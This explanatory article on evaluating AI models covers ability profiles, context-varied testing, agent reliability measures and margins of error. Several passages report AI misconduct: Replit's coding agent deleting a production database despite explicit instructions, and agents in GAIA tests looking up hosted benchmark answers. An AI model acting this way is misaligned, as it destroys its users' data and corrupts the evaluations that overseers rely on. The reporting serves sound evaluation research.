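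The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the term more broadly in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. She writes that people who are good at one kind of problem are often good at similar ones, but an AI system can solve one problem and unexpectedly fail at another like it. As an example, she cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The small kiwis still count, so the total is 190, but a model that subtracts them gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with these additions.

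The jaggedness Mitchell describes includes unevenness between abilities and between versions of the same problem. A profile of abilities measures only the first. Her claim that skill at one task fails to predict skill at similar ones needs qualifying, because models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on others. But this pattern concerns average scores, and models can still fail surprisingly on single items.

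Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure the unevenness between abilities. They first express a model's result on each test as a *z-score*, the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Each *z*-score is limited to a range such as −3 to +3 so that one vastly superhuman skill does not outweigh all the others. The set of *z*-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of those scores around their own mean.

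The example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On AIME, people average 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z* is 6.96/3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, so its *z* is −23.2/22.8 = −1.02. The mean of the two *z*-scores is 0.49. With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the *z*-scores, or 1.50. The last row of the table adds an imaginary model that answers everything correctly.

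| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores on both | +2.50 | +1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Morris and colleagues interpret the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 as a sign that Gemini became smoother, though they stress that the figures only illustrate the method. The last row supports their caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the highest possible *z* in mathematics, so almost any improvement had to come from the puzzles and reduce the index. Even a model that never makes a mistake looks somewhat jagged, because the highest possible *z* differs between the two tests.

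The two human groups also differ in skill. The people who sit AIME are unusually good at mathematics, and Morris and colleagues call them experts, while the puzzle scores represent ordinary performance. If the two Gemini models were compared with ordinary adults on both tests, they would probably reach the limit of +3 in mathematics, and their indices would then be about 2.01 and 1.26.

The index also reduces the profile to a single number, so it doesn't show what a model is good or bad at, which is what a user most needs to know. A model with the opposite profile, good at puzzles and bad at mathematics, could have the same index. A model two standard deviations below people at everything would have an index of 0 and count as perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues accept that the index loses detail and suggest it mainly for tracking change between versions. The profile is far more useful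 for choosing a model.

### Letting the data find the abilities

With ADeLe, researchers decide in advance which abilities to measure. A different approach is to infer them from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit AI research institute, does this with a version of item response theory that allows several abilities. In a standard form of this model with two abilities, the chance of a correct answer is

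1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂ − *c*)))

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's abilities, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are how much the question depends on each, and *c* reflects its difficulty. Suppose a model has abilities of 1 and −1, and *c* is 0. It has an 82% chance on a question with weights of 1.5 and 0, and an 18% chance on one with weights of 0 and 1.5. A benchmark containing equal numbers of both would give it 50%, which describes neither.

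Ai2 applied its method to the answers that 100 open-weight models gave to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The software used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

Most benchmarks matched their labels, but BBQ, the test of social bias, did not. Models' scores on it correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Desai and colleagues had found much the same by comparing rankings, so the result does not depend on one method. Scores on WMDP, where a model does well by not providing dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, so a model could look safer just by being less able.

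The method can also separate groups of questions within a benchmark. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that check for needless refusals. The harmful requests mostly measured safety, while the harmless ones were more closely related to general reasoning. HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests were closely related to safety, but its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less so. In both benchmarks, a total score combines results that a customer may want to see separately.

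BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of a model's answers to questions it had not seen the model attempt, compared with 70% for a forecast based on the model's overall benchmark score. But the benchmark average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen unseen questions. The profile therefore helps predict which questions a model will fail, but it doesn't improve on the average for predicting which model will get more of them right.

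Ai2 acknowledges that a different collection of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and the other ten came from a safety suite, so the two dimensions were, unsurprisingly, reasoning and safety. All the models also dated from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2's analysis is good evidence of what these benchmarks have in common, but it is not good evidence that AI systems have two basic abilities.

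### Who chooses the abilities?

The number of abilities in a profile varies widely. Ai2 found two. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, splits the Epoch index into four skills, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models. ADeLe has 18 scales, and *Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of them to select small sets of test questions. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 dimensions for mathematics alone. Morris and colleagues mention catalogues of work that list 232 activities or about 14,000 skills.

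The choice of abilities affects any total calculated from the profile. If an evaluator added a second mathematics test on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored +1.99, the model's mean would rise from 0.49 to 0.99 although it was no better at anything. This is the problem of weights again. Someone who reads the scores separately avoids it, but still sees only the abilities the designer included.

Designers can choose the abilities in a profile in several ways, and Morris and colleagues recommend choosing according to who will read it. Categories from psychology are few and fairly stable, but it is unclear how well they predict useful work. Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier for a buyer to interpret, but the list can become very long. Categories based on what people use AI for suit policymakers, though they will always lag behind changes in the economy.

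Many designers of profiles take their list of abilities from psychology, in particular from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities based on decades of test results. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a ten-part profile of human cognitive abilities to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence. A reader can take in ten parts at a glance and would see if a model reasoned well but remembered badly.

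Human categories of ability may not describe machines. Psychologists separate two abilities when people who are good at one are not always good at the other, and the same division need not exist among models. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they considered them uninformative about AI. Mitchell also points out that tests for people are designed on the assumption that nobody has memorised large parts of the internet. A score that predicts success for a person may therefore predict little for a language model.

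The ADeLe results partly test ADeLe's own categories. If a scale captures something that makes items hard for models, models should succeed less often as the demand rises. They did on 17 of the 18 scales, among items where the given demand was the highest or joint highest. The exception was spatial reasoning, where higher demand did not go with more failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small number of suitable items, and they may be right. Until the scale is tested on more of them, a model's spatial score deserves little trust.

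With only six of the 18 demands, including the chance of guessing, AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74, almost the same as with the full set. Zhou and colleagues warn against dropping the others, because the most informative demands differed between model families and might differ again on future tasks. That is a good reason to keep measuring them, but it isn't evidence that each is a separate ability in a machine. For instance, reasoning models may have improved at "understanding other minds" because the few questions about it were logic puzzles about people.

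### Can a language model rate the items?

Having people make all 289,944 of ADeLe's ratings would be far too expensive, so GPT-4o makes them, and the results depend on its judgement. To check that judgement, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of items, then discuss their ratings until they reached a consensus. On an index where 0.7 or more usually counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, while the five people's agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83.

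Other language models can also produce the ratings, but they need to be fairly capable. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, and forecasts based on its ratings were about as good as those based on GPT-4o's. Agreement was 0.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and using its ratings lowered AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.75 to 0.71.

Easy cases can produce high average agreement. For more than half of the sampled items, both the human raters and GPT-4o rated the demand for spatial reasoning at 0, which is an easy judgement when a question doesn't involve space. Agreement would be more informative if it were reported only for items that demand at least some of the ability being rated.

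Raters can also agree about a scale whose levels do not mean what its designers intended. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues tie each level to human success. At level *l*, a group of 10ˡ people should have more than a 95% chance of containing at least one who can solve the item. This means that about one person in four could solve an item at level 1, and about three in 10,000 could solve one at level 4. Yet their 2025 paper suggests that a well-known puzzle about false beliefs might be at level 4. In the puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and one has to say where Sally will look for it. Most young schoolchildren can answer that. The levels therefore seem to describe increasingly complex demands, which can still be useful, rather than measure how many people would succeed.

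### Context within each ability

A profile can predict the effect of a change in context when that change alters an item's demands. Turning a short mathematics problem into a long story probably raises its demand ratings for comprehension and for finding relevant information. If a model is weaker at these than at mathematics, its profile gives a reason to expect the lower scores that Cao and colleagues found, whereas its average score on the original problems does not.

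But many changes that affect models' performance don't change the demands of the task. Zhou and colleagues note that two very similar wordings of a question would typically get the same ratings even if a model answered one correctly and the other wrongly. Their method treats the difference in results as noise. The kiwi problem is probably a borderline case, since a careful rater might raise the demand rating by a level to account for having to ignore the small kiwis, or might not notice any difference.

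An ability score can be an average over contexts, just like a benchmark score. Suppose that a model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5 when it receives a question by itself and 3.5 when the question comes at the end of a long conversation. An evaluator who tests both equally will report about 4. If the logistic slope *k* is 1, that score implies that the model has a 50% chance of answering a level-4 item correctly, but the true chance is 62% for the isolated question and 38% in the conversation. Adding more abilities to the profile would not reveal this difference, because it occurs within a single ability.

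A system's profile also varies with its setup. Morris and colleagues define their profile by comparing a model without tools with people without tools, and suggest also measuring complete systems with their tools and interfaces. They add that the profile users experience may differ from the one benchmarks show, for example because people find it hard to write good prompts. The British study of medical advice found such a gap.

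The remedy is to measure the profile in more than one context. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the items whose demands were nearly the same, and the remaining 6,179 gave almost the same profiles as the full set of 16,108. Running the reduced set in two setups would therefore take 12,358 questions, fewer than one run of the full set. If the two profiles agreed, a buyer could rely on either with more confidence, and if they differed on one ability, an evaluator would know to test that ability further.

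## How can a test vary the context on purpose?

An evaluator can vary the context on purpose by running the same questions in two setups. In a fuller version, the evaluator keeps the task fixed, chooses contexts that matter for a stated use, runs each task several times in each context, and reports results for each context as well as overall.

### The basic design

Suppose an airline wants to know whether an AI agent can handle refund requests. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers. The airline might count even a correct refund as a failure if the agent paid it without checking the customer's identity. Its envelope might include hurried customers and a booking database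 that sometimes fails to respond.

The evaluator then lists contexts within the envelope and samples from them, preferably in the proportions that occur in real requests. The correct outcome of each task has to stay the same across contexts. If the airline owes a customer $180, the evaluator can add typos to the customer's message, but can't change the fare so that the airline owes $90, because that would be a new task. Each task needs several runs in each context to allow for chance. An invented test might give these results (in per cent).

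| Context | Share of requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear message | 60 | 90 |
| Message with typos and abbreviations | 25 | 84 |
| Database fails to respond at first | 15 | 40 |

The total is 0.60 × 90 + 0.25 × 84 + 0.15 × 40 = 81%. The separate rows also suggest a remedy. If the airline passed requests to its staff whenever the database failed, the agent would succeed on 75/85, or 88%, of the remaining requests. If the pattern reappeared in a second test, it would be an if-then signature of the agent.

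The number of contexts grows quickly when several features vary. Four features with three versions each make 81 combinations, so 50 tasks with five runs per combination would take 20,250 runs. Changing one feature at a time from a standard context requires only nine contexts and 2,250 runs, but this smaller design would not detect that an agent can handle typos and database failures separately but not together. As a compromise, testers can draw combinations at random, which shows the average effect of each feature but reveals little about any one combination.

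### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of such a test. It begins with failures that a success rate would not have revealed. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A New York City chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

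Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems, and derived four dimensions of reliability with twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeating a task under the same conditions | Outcome; kinds of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Keeping accuracy when conditions change | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
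| Predictability | Match between stated confidence and success | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Breaking rules during a task | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination, the AUROC of its confidence ratings, measures whether successes tend to get higher ratings than failures. The Brier score combines the two, and here equals 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

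The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other has 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, because the researchers excluded 24 that others had found to contain errors.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In further runs, software changed the names of data fields and the format of dates, or made tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for rule violations.

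### Two agents with the same accuracy

For consistency of outcome, let *p*ₜ be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on task *t*. With *T* tasks, the score is

consistency = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In an invented example, agent C solves each of ten tasks 70% of the time, while agent D always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Every task then scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 for C and 1 for D.

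| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 1 |
| At least one success in four runs | 99% | 70% |
| Four successes in four runs | 24% | 70% |

The last row shows the chance that all four runs succeed, averaged over tasks. Evaluators call this pass^4, in contrast to pass@4, which needs only one success. For C it is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

A company could give D the seven tasks it always solves and keep the other three for its staff, which it could not do with C. But C would be the better choice where the company can easily check each result, for example by running software tests on code, because the company could have C try again after a failure.

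Consistency needs to be reported alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every task also gets a consistency score of 1. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting the chance that all runs succeed, which avoids this problem.

The preprint's formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Outside researchers noticed the error, and the final version uses the formula above.

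The corrected score still tends to be too high when there are few runs, because chance makes the results look more uniform than they are. With *K* runs its expected value is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, so agent C would average about 0.33 over five runs. The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues want to keep reliability separate from capability. An agent that succeeds half the time overall can score anything from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds 80% of the time cannot score below 0.36.

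### How much did reliability improve?

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results for all 15 agents, and the table shows three of them. The reliability score is the average of the last three columns, where the Brier score measures predictability.

| Agent with the | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
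| highest reliability | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 0.63 and reliability by 0.16, both on a scale from 0 to 1. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. The gains close 76% of the gap to a perfect score for accuracy and 52% for reliability. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by the software vendor causaLens, quotes yearly gains on GAIA of roughly 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, but these figures come from the preprint with the faulty formula.

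Most of the gain in reliability comes from predictability, and part of the gain in predictability may reflect higher accuracy. An agent that always states 90% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.35 if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, though its ratings would be equally uninformative either way. Discrimination, which does not rise with accuracy in this way, was 0.57 for the least accurate agent and 0.54 for the most accurate, both close to guessing. The most reliable agent reached 0.75, so some models do give useful warnings of failure.

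Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Most agents scored high on robustness, but the test of tool faults was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, and the published pseudocode allows up to three retries with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%, would end in an error. Rewording the questions caused larger losses for some agents, especially on GAIA, where reading a question slightly differently can lead to a different web search. The rewording measure compares only total accuracy before and after the change, so it doesn't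 detect the kind of instability on individual questions that nonsense text revealed.

The study gives good evidence that accuracy and consistency can diverge, but weaker evidence of how far reliability lags behind. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given early warning of the Replit and New York failures. This is plausible, but they matched the measures to the failures afterwards, which does not show that a low score predicts failure.

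### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score but leave it out of overall reliability. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A severe violation counts as 1, a medium one as 0.5 and a minor one as 0.25.

Suppose an agent deletes customer records in one task out of 100, a violation with a severity of 1, and breaks no rules in the others. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. One real agent in Princeton University's tracker violated rules in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still had a safety score of 0.97.

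Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a requirement, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. The separate safety score is still an average, however, which makes rare disasters look small. A buyer also needs to see how many severe violations occurred and what happened in each. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. These findings depend on a language model's judgement, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

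### Adding facts about the user

Typos and tool faults should not change the right outcome, but facts about the user sometimes should. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. If a benchmark omits these facts, judges have to guess what the user needed.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when evaluators add the missing facts. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets. GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some queries in more than one category.

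Three language models then decided which queries needed more context and wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For someone planning a trip to Switzerland, one question was about the budget, with "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury" as answers. All three models agreed that 1,881 queries needed context, and the researchers kept only the follow-up questions that all three considered important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. People who checked the material for 154 queries judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

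Judges compared answers from pairs of models when nobody received the added facts, when only the judges did, and when both the models and the judges did. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won in one of the three pairs. The rest were ties.

| Who received the facts | GPT-4o, human judges | Gemini 1.5 Flash, human judges | GPT-4o, AI judges | Gemini 1.5 Flash, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
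| Nobody | 40 | 49 | 39 | 53 |
| Judges only | 41 | 51 | 54 | 46 |
| Models and judges | 53 | 33 | 68 | 32 |

Both the human and AI judges preferred Gemini without the added facts and GPT-4o when the models and judges all had them. The reversal is better established for the AI judges, who assessed all 1,881 queries. The human judges assessed only 100 per condition, so Gemini's lead among them without the facts was at most eight queries. When only the judges had the facts, the answers were the same as those given without them, yet the AI judges switched to GPT-4o and the human judges did not. The AI judges may have checked the listed facts more mechanically.

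Judges also agreed more often when given added facts. Agreement here means the share of judgements that match the most common verdict on a query. Among people, it rose from 68–74% to 73–77%, depending on the pair of models, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. People still disagreed a good deal, since three judges choosing at random among two answers and a tie would average 63%. Among AI judges, agreement rose by 2 to 10 points, and every increase was significant.

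The method can also show which users a model's standard answers suit. An AI judge rated GPT-4o's answers as better suited to Western users and to people with middle or high incomes. The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is tentative.

### Costs and objections

Varying the context takes many more runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports over 500 benchmark runs for the 14 models in the preprint, or about 18 per model on each benchmark. In its draft guidance, NIST treated the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Princeton responds that repeated runs are essential because they measure consistency, which is a separate property. This is correct, because a single run on thousands of tasks could show that two agents both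 have 70% accuracy, but not which of them fails unpredictably. The expense is easier to justify for an agent that acts alone than for one whose suggestions a person reviews.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones, so greater capability does not yet make the expense pointless. They accept that it would for an agent that never failed, because such an agent would also be reliable.

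Someone also has to choose the contexts. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, and they say that other scaffolds could give quite different results. Because people may disagree about what matters, they let users of the results change the weight of each measure or drop one. For example, a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, so its users might give consistency less weight. But changing the weights can't show how a system behaves in a context that nobody tested. Results also go out of date, and Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

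Contexts constructed for a test may be unlike anything users produce. Few people would include nine facts about themselves with a question about coffee. Malaviya and colleagues answer that an assistant could ask for such facts or remember them from earlier conversations, but they did not test whether fewer facts would give the same results. GPT-4o's rewordings may also be more uniform than real messages, as simulated patients were more uniform than real ones in the British medical study. Sampling from real conversations would help, if users agree to it.

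Finally, developers can train for the listed contexts. Rabanser and colleagues propose benchmarks that generate new variations for each test, such as different field names, tool versions and faults. Training for these variations is fine if it also helps with the changes users encounter, as training on story problems helped with new stories. To check whether it does, an evaluator can keep some *types* of context secret, for example by publishing the tests with typos and tool faults but not the ones with contradictory documents.

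New variations also make it harder to look up answers. Some agents in the GAIA tests went straight to websites that hosted the benchmark's answers, and some file paths contained the benchmark's name, which could have revealed that the task was a test. Before the final runs, the researchers blocked common answer sites and removed the name from the paths.

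## How should the uncertainty of a score be stated?

Even a test that varies the context uses only some of the possible items, wordings and runs, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. Evaluators express this uncertainty as a margin of error. Most margins account for very few of the evaluator's choices, so readers need to know which ones.

### The ordinary standard error

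Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard statistics for evaluations of language models. He treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a very large imaginary set of similar items. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on the drawn items and the average on the whole set. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent items correctly, the standard error is

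√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 70% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the interval runs from 66% to 74%. If evaluators repeatedly drew 500 items and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average score on the whole set from which the items were drawn.

The margin covers only the random variation in which items the evaluator drew and, if the model answered each item only once, in the answers themselves. Another prompt, grader or agent software might have changed the score by ten points, and the margin would not reflect that. Someone who only wants to know the model's accuracy on those 500 items doesn't need to allow for the draw, and NIST points out that the ordinary interval is then too wide.

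Repeating each item reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. With one answer per item, one-third of the score's variance comes from differences between items and two-thirds from randomness in the answers. Averaging four answers per item halves the total variance, and averaging more can remove at most two-thirds of it.

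Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove chance, though it may take less compute than repeated sampling. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always be right, and one that had a 40% chance will always be wrong. In this example, the total variance stays the same, but all of it is now between items, where repeated sampling cannot reduce it.

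### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that every item provides independent evidence. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in English will often fail it in German too. Miller therefore recommends *clustered* standard errors, which allow for correlation between items in the same group. For Anthropic models, clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points and tripled it on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text.

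If each group has *V* items and the scores of two items in the same group correlate at *ρ*, the standard error is about √(1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*) times what it would be if all the items were independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small mathematics model answered 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

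The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide with ten templates as with 100, but it contained the model's score on the full set of problems only 51% of the time with ten, compared with 99% with 100. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 from a separate set of problems, which gives a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. Widening the intervals in this way brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

Qiu also drew 40 coding tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, sometimes all from a single software project. Those single-project samples needed separate data to estimate how much projects differ. Resampling whole projects, a common method, cannot measure that difference from one project, and none of the intervals it produced contained the score on the full benchmark. Intervals based on earlier systems' results contained it about 95% of the time.

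### Comparing two models

Suppose that a second model scores 75% on the same 500 items, with a standard error of 1.94 points. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 1.94²) = 2.82. The margin is then 5.5 points, so the 5-point lead could be due to chance. But both models answered the same items and probably found many of the same ones hard. If their item scores correlate at *r*, the standard error of the difference is

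√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With *r* = 0.5, this is 2.00 and the margin falls to 3.9 points. The lead now exceeds the margin, without the evaluator collecting any more answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, also recommends paired comparisons because they cancel noise that the models share.

Miller illustrates the method with two invented models. Galleon leads by 2.5 points in mathematics, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 in coding and 2.7 in multilingual mathematics. Dreadnought wins more benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because the first benchmark has 5,000 questions, the second has 164 and the third consists of groups of translated questions. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon. That goes a little too far, because Dreadnought may well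 be the better coder. The interval for coding runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon.

Pairing also removes the effect of a prompt wording that helps both models equally, but not the advantage of a wording that suits only one of them. Sclar and colleagues often found wordings of the second kind.

### When the benchmark is small

Miller calculates that, under one plausible set of assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 independent items to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. Many demanding benchmarks are far smaller, because experts have to write and check every task. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using the ordinary formula for such small benchmarks. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which shows that averages of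 many independent results follow a bell curve, but the curve may fit badly when there are few results.

In their simulations with 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That error is modest, but the formula fails at the extremes. If a model answers 20 out of 20 items correctly, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and so is the margin, even though 20 items can't show that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, both put the lower end at about 84%.

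### One wording or ten

Like Qiu with a single software project, an evaluator who uses one prompt wording cannot tell from the results how much the score depends on the wording. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* for measurements with several sources of variation. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the topic and the examiner as well as the pupil. Researchers using the theory estimate a variance component for each source, then use these components to calculate how many topics and examiners are needed for a dependable mark.

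Suppose that the score of 70% would vary between equally sensible wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. With *n* items and *w* wordings, the 95% margin in points is

1.96 × √(2,100/*n* + 16/*w*)

Here 2,100 is 0.7 × 0.3 in squared percentage points, and 16 is the square of 4.

| Items | Wordings | Variance from items | Variance from wordings | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1, effect ignored | 4.2 | – | 4.0 |
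| 500 | 1 | 4.2 | 16 | 8.8 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.42 | 16 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 10 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The ordinary margin of 4 points is less than half the real one. Adding nine wordings almost halves the real margin, while adding 4,500 items hardly reduces it. Testing all 500 items in all ten wordings would take 5,000 answers, but giving each wording to a different random 50 items also produces a margin of 4.7 and takes only 500 answers, the same as the original test.

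The calculation assumes that the wordings are drawn independently from the ones that matter. Ten paraphrases by the same language model may share a style, and if their effects correlate at 0.5, the last margin rises from 4.7 to about 7.1. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks. Each question usually has only one wording, and the same people or process produced all the wordings, so their effects may not cancel out over many questions.

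The formula also assumes that a wording helps or harms every item equally (no interaction) and that a repeated question always gets the same answer (no sampling noise). Neither assumption is realistic. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, found that irrelevant text raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others. But these simplifications have little effect on the margin here, because the figure of 2,100 already includes all the variation between answers in one wording. If a third of that variation came from chance and from wordings that suited particular items, asking every item in all ten wordings would average out most of that third, and the margin would be about 4.2 instead of 4.7.

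The uncertainty in the standard deviation of 4 is more serious. If an evaluator calculated it from ten wordings, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.8 to 7.3. Earlier tests of similar models can help, as they did for Qiu.

Nobody can predict how each user will phrase a request, so it makes sense to treat wordings as a random draw and include their effect in the margin of error. But a company usually knows which agent software, or harness, it will use, so a separate score for each harness is more useful than one score with a wide margin. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another at maximum effort, and "81%, give or take 18" would describe either result poorly.

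### Models with several levels

Real tests often have more levels than items and wordings. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The framework fits one *hierarchical* statistical model to all the results, with repeated answers grouped by item, items by subject, and subjects by broader domain. The evaluator can also add effects for prompts or agent software.

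A hierarchical model estimates each subject's score partly from the other subjects, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an AI model averages 60% across subjects and gets nine out of ten chemistry items right. If the hierarchical model gives the overall average as much weight as 20 items, 12 of them correct, its estimate for chemistry is (9 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 70%. With 180 correct answers out of 200, the estimate would be (180 + 12)/(200 + 20), or 87%, because the other subjects matter less when there are more chemistry results.

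According to Luettgau and colleagues, this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which is useful when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. But it assumes that the subjects resemble each other, so a model that really is unusually good at chemistry would get the same 70%. A tester looking for dangerous knowledge might want to avoid that.

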